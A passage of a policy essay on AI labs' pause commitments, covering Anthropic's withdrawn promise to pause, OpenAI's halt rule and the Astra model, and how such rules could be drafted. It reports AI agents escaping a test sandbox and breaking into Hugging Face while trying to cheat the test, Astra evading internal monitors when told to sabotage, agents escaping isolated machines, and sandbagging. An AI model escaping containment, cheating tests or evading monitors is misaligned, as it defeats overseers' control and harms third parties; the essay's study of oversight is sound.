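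His last argument matters most to anyone designing a pause commitment. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means stopping for years, everyone who assesses the model has a reason to conclude that it hasn't. Under the old policy, Karnofsky writes, Anthropic would constantly have needed to argue either that its models were below the thresholds or that its safeguards were adequate. He thought this was already damaging its assessment of risk. European governments did much the same over the French and German deficits. If a lab will continue anyway, outsiders are better off if it admits the danger than if it convinces itself there is none.

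I expect this problem in any lab that judges its own models, although Karnofsky gives no example of Anthropic reaching a false conclusion. Instead of removing the consequence, the company could have let somebody else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, as the organisers of drug trials hand interim results to an independent committee. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisation yet does this work for AI. That was a fair description of early 2026, but it is a reason to help build such an organisation.

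Karnofsky thinks the old policy did some good. He believes Anthropic would not otherwise have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), because the work required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He concludes that a public target works when it is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic similarly reports that it was able to meet the ASL-3 standard alone and at reasonable cost. This is discouraging for a promise to pause, because the public most needs a lab to keep that promise when doing so is expensive.

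### The critics and the replies

Karnofsky expected some people to be upset. He writes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

Several people who replied to his post thought this understated what had happened. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He had been asking whether Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. He said they disputed that Anthropic had made that promise, but told him the policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to abandon the rule that it would stop if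 they were not in place.

Karnofsky answered that he had always expected big changes, because a new kind of policy is unlikely to be right the first time. He said he had never seen a voluntary pause as one of the policy's main goals, which were to push companies to build safeguards, to test ideas for regulation and to build agreement about the risks. He guessed that there was some truth in the complaints about broken promises, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had relied on it. Another defender of the policy, whose earlier words critics had quoted, said he had only claimed that the text made clear when Anthropic would pause, not that Anthropic would never change the text. His critic replied that a pause therefore depended on an unwritten condition, that Anthropic's leaders still thought pausing was a good idea.

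Anthropic's published statements support the account of the private conversations, though that account is one man's recollection and other employees may have been more careful. The company had called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of a policy it was adopting unilaterally, so an outsider could reasonably conclude that it would pause even if others didn't. Williams and Freund, who largely accept the reasons for the change, also write that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding.

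Another critic questioned the argument about careless rivals. A company is careful or careless because of what it does, not by nature. If a careful company takes the same risks as a careless one to keep up, it is no longer clear why the world should want it to stay ahead. Anthropic can reply that it would still do more safety research and be more open about the dangers. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim than the one Anthropic made in 2023.

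Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to accept it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the existing risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they think was the best option. They worried less than others about losing the promise, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to keep it.

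They still have several complaints. They think that without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model that is too dangerous, because doing so would no longer visibly break its word. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but defends a release would attract far less attention. Other companies may copy the retreat but not the new reports. Anthropic could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases its most capable models. They conclude that whether the new policy turns out better than the old one depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

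### Why the promise failed

Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic learned that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which is a good reason to redesign a policy that depended on those tests. But some of its other reasons were not new. In 2023 it had already warned that ASL-4 might require methods nobody had yet invented. It also says it recognised from the start that one company might find the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and that it hoped governments would be ready to help by then. Karnofsky describes the lack of political support as old news.

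Changed incentives explain more. Anthropic was counting on governments to act, but American policy moved towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic had misjudged what others would do, not its own restraint. Yet it concedes in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others press on without strong protections, had "not yet arisen", so it was responding to pressure it expected, much of which was foreseeable in 2023. One critic also observed that Anthropic's leaders stood to become very rich when the company went public, the kind of incentive that grows as the time to keep a promise approaches.

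Some evidence also suggests that the promise was never as firm as it sounded. Anthropic wrote at the start of version 1.0 that the framework would evolve over time. When METR introduced the idea in 2023, it suggested that companies leave themselves room to continue if others rushed ahead, provided they told their staff, their board and the authorities that their work was no longer safe. Karnofsky believes that companies weren't planning to take the most demanding measures alone, whether or not Anthropic rewrote its policy. But Anthropic's first exception clause was considerably narrower than the one METR suggested, so Anthropic passed up an easy way out. It did keep the power to amend the policy, which eventually served the same purpose.

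Showing overconfidence directly would require knowing how likely Anthropic's leaders thought they were to pause when they made the promise, and no such forecast is public. If they privately put the chance at 80% and then found the sacrifice unacceptable as soon as they worked out what it was, they misjudged themselves, but if they put it at 10%, they misled everyone else. The lack of any penalty fits both explanations, though what employees reportedly told outsiders suggests that at least some of them sincerely expected the company to keep its promise.

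Karnofsky's account of how the promise ended resembles the experiments on restraint. In 2023 a pause was a remote possibility, and Anthropic presented its willingness to pause as a selling point. By 2025 people at the company were working out what the next level would require, and it looked like a halt that might last for years. Nothing had yet forced the company to stop, but the promise looked different once somebody had estimated what the company would have to give up. Congress similarly rewrote its deficit targets when the cuts were approaching. I suspect that the company contained both sincere believers in the pause and people who saw the policy mainly as a model for regulation, and that it never settled what it would do if the regulation didn't come.

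### What Anthropic did without the promise

Some of the revisions since February have tightened the policy. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Other revisions have loosened the policy, including one in July. Since then, the company has had to share unredacted Risk Reports with only 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read them. Anthropic has also met some of its non-binding goals. In October 2026, it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months before its target date, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. That is a good sign for the new approach, but meeting this goal didn't require the company to slow down.

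In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, and he feared that a more capable swarm could do the same on a catastrophic scale within 6 to 12 months. He added that slowing down did not mean halting training. Anthropic committed to only one of his proposed steps unilaterally, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

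Two months later, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the threshold for AI-accelerated research, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had already warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. On 9 November it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

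The declaration may have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of 15 July, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic had made the threshold harder to meet on 8 July. Since April, the test had been whether AI progress was running, or would soon run, at twice the rate the company would expect without AI's help. The new test also required the rate to be twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen without such help, and further acceleration to be likely, not just possible. Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture runaway progress, not cases in which AI merely made up for a slowdown elsewhere. That makes sense, but because the change came only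 a week before the date METR assessed, outsiders can't easily tell whether the new definition was better or just convenient.

These events give some support to Karnofsky's argument about triggers that hurt the company declaring them. Once a declaration no longer meant an automatic halt, Anthropic made one based on what it expected. But if METR's suspicion is right, the company was still months late, even though it had much less to lose by being prompt. Securities law may also have contributed to the declaration, since companies that are selling shares have to tell investors about important risks.

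Crossing the threshold didn't by itself oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Its promise to delay also required either that it have a clear lead or that its rivals be careful enough. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic probably lacks a clear lead, and nobody has shown that its rivals are careful enough.

On 30 November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic nevertheless announced that it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment,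 meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The company would also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next.

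Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues. The estimate comes from a model of future AI progress, so the exact figure is very uncertain, but it would have to be too low by a factor of about 15 for the delay to postpone those capabilities by the full six weeks.

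Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a delay can hurt a company badly in a race without changing much for everyone else. The harm to the company matters more as evidence about restraint, and by that measure the delay counts in Anthropic's favor, since the company accepted a real disadvantage that no rule seems to have required. The case for version 3.0 might also have led one to expect Anthropic to avoid this sort of lone sacrifice. But a delay of six weeks is much easier to accept than the pause of several years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. Anthropic also chose when to begin, set the standard it had to meet, and will decide when it has met it.

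### A new promise to stop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds in brackets a prediction about what Anthropic would do in far worse circumstances: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

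Taken at face value, Amodei's statement goes further than the promise Anthropic withdrew, because it contains no exception for rivals. But it lacks almost everything a pause commitment needs. Amodei doesn't say what evidence would change the company's mind, whose belief would count, what would stop or for how long. The trigger is a change of belief among people with a great deal to lose from it. Outsiders can't observe that, whereas they could at least argue over the old policy's trigger, which was a finding about a model.

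Karnofsky's argument about pause triggers applies even more strongly here. If a team will hesitate to conclude that a model is dangerous when it expects a pause to follow, a company's leaders will hesitate much more to conclude that they can't build AI safely at all, because that would end their business. Even honest leaders could keep finding the next safety plan promising enough to try. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz already complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

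The statement is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reasons for dropping its earlier promise. If the company concluded that nobody could build very powerful AI safely, but its rivals and the Chinese government disagreed and carried on, the argument from February would still apply, since a lone halt would leave the least careful developers to set the pace. Anthropic would need a reason to stop despite the argument that had persuaded it to give up a promise to pause. A company might refuse on principle to build something it expected to be disastrous, even if somebody else would build it anyway, and Karnofsky thinks a lone pause could be right for reasons other than its consequences. But Amodei gives no such reason.

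The remark is only in brackets, and he may not have meant it as a commitment, but readers will still tend to treat it as one, as they did with what Anthropic wrote in 2023. In February Karnofsky said he had a private document describing the circumstances in which he thought Anthropic should pause alone, and that he might publish a version of it. He has very little confidence that anyone can define those circumstances precisely enough for a binding rule, though even an imprecise list would give outsiders something to compare with what the company does.

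## OpenAI's halt rule and the Astra model

When Anthropic delayed its next model, it had already withdrawn its general promise to pause. OpenAI still had such a promise in August 2026, when tests suggested that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the level at which OpenAI had promised to stop development. OpenAI slowed down for several weeks but seems never to have stopped all work on Astra, and it released the model less than a month after the warning.

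### The rule and who applies it

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can, given only a general goal, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified "safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

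OpenAI had not written that standard when it adopted the rule. The framework's appendices describe safeguards and security practices only for models at the High level, one step below. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed this out soon after the framework appeared. The post also argued that the High standard is too vague to mean much, because OpenAI only has to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which would be the right aim at any level of danger. OpenAI therefore left the hardest part of its promise to be written later, when it would be under the most pressure to choose a standard that was easy to meet.

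OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision on whether a model is Critical and whether to accept any risk that remains after the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group can only advise, and is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That instruction is sensible for most product launches but odd for a group that may have to recommend a halt.

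That summer it also became unclear who was doing the underlying assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had judged whether models posed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to its head of safety. Each kind of risk has a separate leader in both accounts, but the accounts differ on whether a team still exists.

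The exception for rivals is in a section on marginal risk, meaning the risk that OpenAI would add to what already exists. If OpenAI lowers its requirements because a less careful rival has gone ahead, it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to prove that it is more protective. When OpenAI introduced the clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

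*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the clause because it might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. This reason is close to Karnofsky's argument that a lab should be able to admit danger without having to stop. The article still does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals.

Rivals can also influence a decision without the exception, because the advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI doesn't have to announce that this affected the result. It does not appear to have used the exception for Astra, since it would have had to say so publicly.

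### From the Hugging Face break-in to Astra's release

The slowdown began with an accident involving other models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents running on the models, mainly an unreleased research model, found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were largely trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had seen agents gain forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening. Similarly, engineers' warnings before the Challenger launch did not reach the people at NASA who needed them.

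OpenAI had not been monitoring the research model during these tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A promise to stop at a certain level of ability is only useful if the lab notices that a model has reached it.

On 20 July OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause came after the incident and affected some of Astra's training, but OpenAI has not given its exact dates.

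On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was introducing isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, better protection for the model's weights and monitoring of Astra whenever it worked as an agent. The company paused Astra activities that did not yet meet the new requirements and let the others continue. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that this may have been the first time a leading lab publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

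By 18 August the two-week pause was over, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads were still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued. OpenAI announced the same day that it would rewrite its framework.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Astra had by then found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were already good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

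OpenAI had some good evidence for that conclusion. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried 56% of the time when it had no production safeguards. But *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage. Six days later, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in these tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. An independent assessor might have reached the same decision or asked for more time.

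### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI wrote on 18 August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Its most precise figure is for monitoring, which uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing power used to run a model) being monitored. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine". That overstates the figure, because the percentage applies only to monitored work and varies considerably even there. OpenAI does not plan to pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

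Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power. That is a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size, and OpenAI would have had to bear this cost after the accident whatever it had promised about Astra.

Lost time probably mattered more. The large training run was on hold for at least ten days, from 18 to 28 August. The hold could have lasted up to 39 days, about as long as Anthropic's six-week delay, if OpenAI stopped the run as soon as it traced the break-in. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which now wants the industry to adopt shared safety thresholds, describes its decision to pause training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage.

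### Whether OpenAI kept its rule

There is a reasonable case that OpenAI followed its halt rule. The halt applies once a model reaches the Critical level, and until 1 September OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might have reached it. For a model that OpenAI expects to become Critical, the framework calls for extra safeguards during development, and OpenAI added them. Even if the halt did apply from 7 August, it would last only until OpenAI had specified suitable standards, and OpenAI had a list of new controls that day. OpenAI was arguably stricter than the rule required, because it paused work until that work met the controls, while the rule required OpenAI only to specify them.

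Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI similarly wrote in the system card that the framework required safeguards even for internal use and that it had paused any workload without them.

On the other hand, most people would take "halt further development" to mean that work on the model stops, and some of Astra's training was still going on in mid-August. OpenAI also imposed its strictest security because Astra might be Critical, so it is hard to see why that possibility was not also enough reason to halt. OpenAI's August announcements and *Path to Astra* discussed the safeguards that Astra needed but did not mention the halt rule or explain why OpenAI allowed some of the work to continue.

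OpenAI restarted its largest run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. If it had announced the rating first, it would have had to explain why the halt rule did not prevent the restart. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the dates to avoid this, and its tests may have taken that long. But the same leaders decide when a model is Critical and when training may resume, so outsiders have to rely on their word about the timing.

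It matters whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, and it does not seem to have published one before it restarted the run. In its August posts, OpenAI listed many controls but did not call them a Critical standard or state how well each one had to work. It came closer on 1 September, when it wrote that its safeguards must stop attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems, and must quickly contain the model if it acts without authorization. But these are goals, and OpenAI did not say what evidence would show that it had met them.

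On that date, OpenAI still linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to its announcement of the April 2025 version. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra appears to have reached Critical before any update. Almost four weeks after the release, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

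The rule doesn't require OpenAI to publish its standards, so a confidential document would have been enough. This makes it as hard to confirm as to refute that OpenAI kept the rule. The wording supports the claim that OpenAI kept the rule better than the claim that OpenAI broke it, mainly because the rule requires so little. Still, anyone who had relied on the ordinary meaning of "halt" would have reason to feel misled.

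### The accident and the promise

OpenAI would probably have slowed down in August even if it had never promised to. The table shows which of the two developments OpenAI gave as the reason for each step.

| What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Stopped frontier models from executing code or using internet-connected tools in research clusters, then resumed case by case | The Hugging Face incident |
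| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release | The incident and Astra together (18 August); the incident (1 September) |
| Paused Astra activities that did not meet the new controls | Astra's possible Critical rating |
| Extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools | Astra's possible Critical rating |
| Kept the largest training run on hold until 28 August | Both |

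The research model behind most of the break-in was not rated Critical, so the halt rule did not cover it, but OpenAI still stopped a lot of work. In the same week as the Astra announcement, an OpenAI technical staff member told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI says its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. The steps that applied only to Astra support this claim.

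The promise probably made some difference. Because OpenAI had named a threshold in advance, its staff were testing for it, and the company announced the worrying result within a day. Without the threshold, it might have tightened security quietly or waited until the release to mention the problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had predicted that the framework was too weak to really constrain OpenAI. That now looks only a little too pessimistic, because no one can say how much OpenAI would have done if the break-in had never happened.

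The accident also made this an unusually easy test of restraint. In the model of present bias, a lab carries on because the gain is immediate and it discounts harm that comes later. By August OpenAI had already suffered some of the harm, and present bias does not discount past harm. Its agents had attacked another company and gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters, and its leaders could expect trouble from customers and governments if this happened again. Stopping would be much harder for a lab that had only a worrying test result and needed a year to build its safeguards.

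### A second pause and an unfinished rewrite

OpenAI soon paused again. In September it stopped training its most capable models after a configuration error let one of its research models reach the internet in a limited way, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed in October after moving work into offline environments and using its strongest models to look for ways out of them, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

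In August, OpenAI had announced better isolation from the internet as one of its main improvements. A new failure so soon afterwards suggests that its standard for resuming may have been too low. OpenAI deserves credit for stopping a second time. But a model had again got onto the internet before training stopped, so OpenAI's record is better evidence that it will pause after an accident than that it will pause to prevent one.

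In May 2026 OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. By August it wanted a broader approach, covering how it monitors, aligns and secures models throughout training. The framework concentrates on testing a model before release, so it was of little use when models caused trouble during internal tests. Extending it is a reasonable response, even though the timing makes it look like a retreat.

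The new version could turn out stricter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The halt rule lets work continue until somebody declares a model Critical, whereas this proposal would require the lab to argue first that continuing is safe. But OpenAI calls these "initial guidelines" and treats the full safety case as an aspiration for now. If OpenAI adopts them and drops the halt rule, it will need a persuasive document to continue, and it would presumably both write and judge that document.

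OpenAI has already adopted a narrower rule with a firmer default. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, without first having to persuade the chief executive that the danger is real. The sacrifice is small, however, because the rule stops one activity at a time while the rest of the company's research continues.

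## Writing the trigger, the decision and the conditions for resuming

Much of the weakness in OpenAI's halt rule came from how it was drafted. Another lab could make different choices, such as what starts the pause, who declares it, what happens if nobody decides, and what ends it. But even a well-drafted rule is of little use if the lab can rewrite it when the rule would require a pause.

### What starts the pause

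The least disputable trigger is a score on a test the lab chose in advance. OpenAI sets such scores for its automated tests and calls them "indicative thresholds". But a lab that pauses only at a high score will sometimes pause too late, because a low score is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since people keep finding better ways to bring those abilities out. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

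Experts can consider what the tests miss, and OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. But the experts know what the company will lose if they decide that it has. When the scores are unclear, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a slower study by outside specialists, but the framework sets no deadline for it. If work continues during the deep dive, an unclear result has the same effect as a reassuring one.

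A lab can also promise to pause when it cannot rule the danger out. OpenAI reached that point with Astra on 7 August and made a positive finding 25 days later. A promise to pause only after a positive finding would not have applied during those 25 days. But nobody can rule a danger out completely, and a lab that had to stop whenever anyone had a doubt would stop constantly or, more likely, discourage people from expressing doubts. So the clause has to specify who must rule the danger out, and by when. In one workable version, a test score triggers an inquiry, and the lab must pause if the inquiry hasn't ruled out the danger by a fixed date.

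The lab must also decide how far below the danger level to set the trigger. Stelling and colleagues recommend a safety margin because dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly. Its size should depend on how long the lab takes to react. Suppose the lab tests its models every three months, needs two months to understand a worrying sign and takes six months to build the safeguards. The trigger should then be an ability that the lab expects its models to reach 11 months before they become dangerous. Two months is realistic for the second step because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, OpenAI took about that long to grasp the significance of its agents' unauthorised internet access.

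A lab that sets its trigger far below the dangerous level of capability may stop work on a harmless model, on evidence that convinces nobody else. It would probably do better to set two thresholds, starting work on safeguards at the lower one and pausing at the higher one if the safeguards aren't ready.

### Who declares it

The team that builds a model knows it best and will usually see the first signs of danger. It also has the most work to lose, which gives it a good reason not to find any. A separate risk officer has less at stake, but few companies describe such a role. The median company in Stelling and colleagues' study scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored 0% for internal audit. An officer whom the chief executive can dismiss would also have little more power than OpenAI's advisory group.

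Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing a team of outsiders inside each lab, with an employee's access and the power to stop any action on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents work outside a sandbox (a closed test environment). The labs would all pay into a common fund, so that none of them paid its own supervisors directly. The outside evaluators Anthropic has invited in have the access but, Rosenbacke and colleagues note, no power to stop anything.

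Outsiders can fail too, because they depend on the lab for information and often for the expertise to understand it. They may also hesitate to act. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and expressed concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

A lab that won't give outsiders the power to pause its work could still let them declare that the trigger has been met, and have its own rule determine what follows. It could also make a pause easier to start than to end. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop the line, and nobody may punish them for it. A lab could similarly let either its risk officer or an outside evaluator start a week-long pause, and require both to agree to end it early. Each false alarm would then delay work by a few days, which is reasonable if missing a real danger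 could lead to irreversible harm.

### What happens if nobody decides

Under OpenAI's halt rule, indecision favours carrying on. The alternative is for work to stop at fixed points until somebody approves the next step.

OpenAI has adopted this default for some decisions. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Reviews are convenient at these points because the company has to make a decision then anyway. But training can go on for months within the research stage. The safety documents OpenAI has proposed for reinforcement learning runs would add a check during that stage.

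Software can also enforce a default. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system fails, so a breakdown can't leave the models running unsupervised.

People take longer to stop work than monitors take to detect a problem. OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured internet name service. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞, the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing serious alerts applied here, the stop took about five times as long as allowed.

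For slower decisions, a lab could make its permissions expire. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving every AI agent an end date, after which it stops unless somebody renews it, and permission to train a model could work the same way. But renewal could become a habit. The person who has to sign will know how much computing power is waiting to be used, and will feel much the same pressure to continue as someone deciding whether to halt. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, "Rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it". Still, once permission expires, a lab can't carry on until it finds someone willing to sign the renewal.

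### What allows work to resume

In August, OpenAI wrote many of its new security requirements while the training runs that had to meet them were already on hold. It had a good reason, since the break-in at Hugging Face had revealed problems that nobody would have listed in 2025. Its agents had used an internal service for downloading software packages as a message board and as a way to reach the internet.

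But a lab that writes its standard during a pause can choose one it is about to meet. Medical researchers guard against the same problem by recording what will count as success before a trial begins. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that otherwise the standard tends to shift to fit the result.

A lab can get most of both advantages by fixing the test in advance and leaving open how to pass it. For example, it might require that a team of experts, helped by the lab's strongest models, try for three weeks to break out of the training environment and fail. When OpenAI ran attacks of this general kind in the autumn, its agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet, and found ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. A list of required security products written a year earlier could easily have missed all three problems. The lab should be free to add tests after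 the trigger, but not to remove any.

A lab can also resume work in parts, as OpenAI did in August, when safety and alignment work had priority. This option makes a pause easier to accept, and so more likely to happen. But resuming in parts also makes it harder to tell whether the pause is still in force, so the lab should publish a list of the work that remains stopped.

### Amendment

The easiest way out of a pause commitment is to change it. OpenAI's chief executive can change the halt rule as easily as approve a product. According to Axios, the company decided to rewrite its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. A lab at that point knows the most about whether its rule makes sense, but it also has the most to gain from weakening it.

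A notice period is probably the best single protection. The lab would publish any weakening of its rule some time before it took effect, say six months, while improvements could apply at once. In the earlier example of present bias, the lab gained 60 by carrying on, the harm was 100, and the lab's β was 0.4. If an amendment takes effect immediately, the lab compares a gain of 60 with a harm that feels like 40, and amends the rule. If the amendment takes effect in six months, the gain is also in the future and feels like only 24, so the lab keeps the rule.

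The delay gives critics time to object, and it needs no outside institution. It wouldn't stop a lab whose gain was larger than the harm it cared about. A lab could also see a trigger coming and give notice early, but it would then at least be deciding before the temptation became immediate. The notice period must also apply to its own removal, or the lab could abolish it first. If Anthropic had been subject to such a rule, the change it made to its threshold for automated research on 8 July 2026 would have taken effect in January 2027. When the company reported its progress to investors in November, it would still have had to use the easier threshold from April.

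Another option is to require approval from a board or trustees, which helps only if they can refuse and their interests differ from the executives'. Anthropic already needs its board's approval for revisions but has still made them often. Giving its trust a veto would be a stronger check than consulting it, as the company does now, although trustees who rely on the executives for technical advice may seldom use the veto.

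The strictest option is to forbid any weakening once a trigger is near. "Near" needs an objective meaning, such as the day a model first reaches an alert score, or the lab will argue about that too. A ban encourages the lab to make changes just before that day, which is a reason to combine it with a notice period. More seriously, the ban could lock in a mistake, as it might have with Anthropic's original threshold for models that can copy themselves. The lab could avoid this by letting an outside evaluator approve a correction during the ban.

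### When a minimum rule is better than discretion

All these restrictions make it harder for a lab to act on what it learns after writing the rule. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) worked out the best compromise for someone who will receive new information but will also be tempted to misuse it.

Their example is a person who divides a sum of money between spending now (c) and saving for later (k). When making the plan, the person wants to maximise

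θ · U(c) + W(k)

but when the time comes, they will maximise

θ · U(c) + β · W(k)

U and W are the values of spending and saving. As before, β is below 1 for someone with present bias. The new term, θ, measures how much the person needs the money now, which might rise if they fall ill. They learn θ only when the time comes, and nobody else can check it, so the planner can't set the right amount in advance but can remove some of the options.

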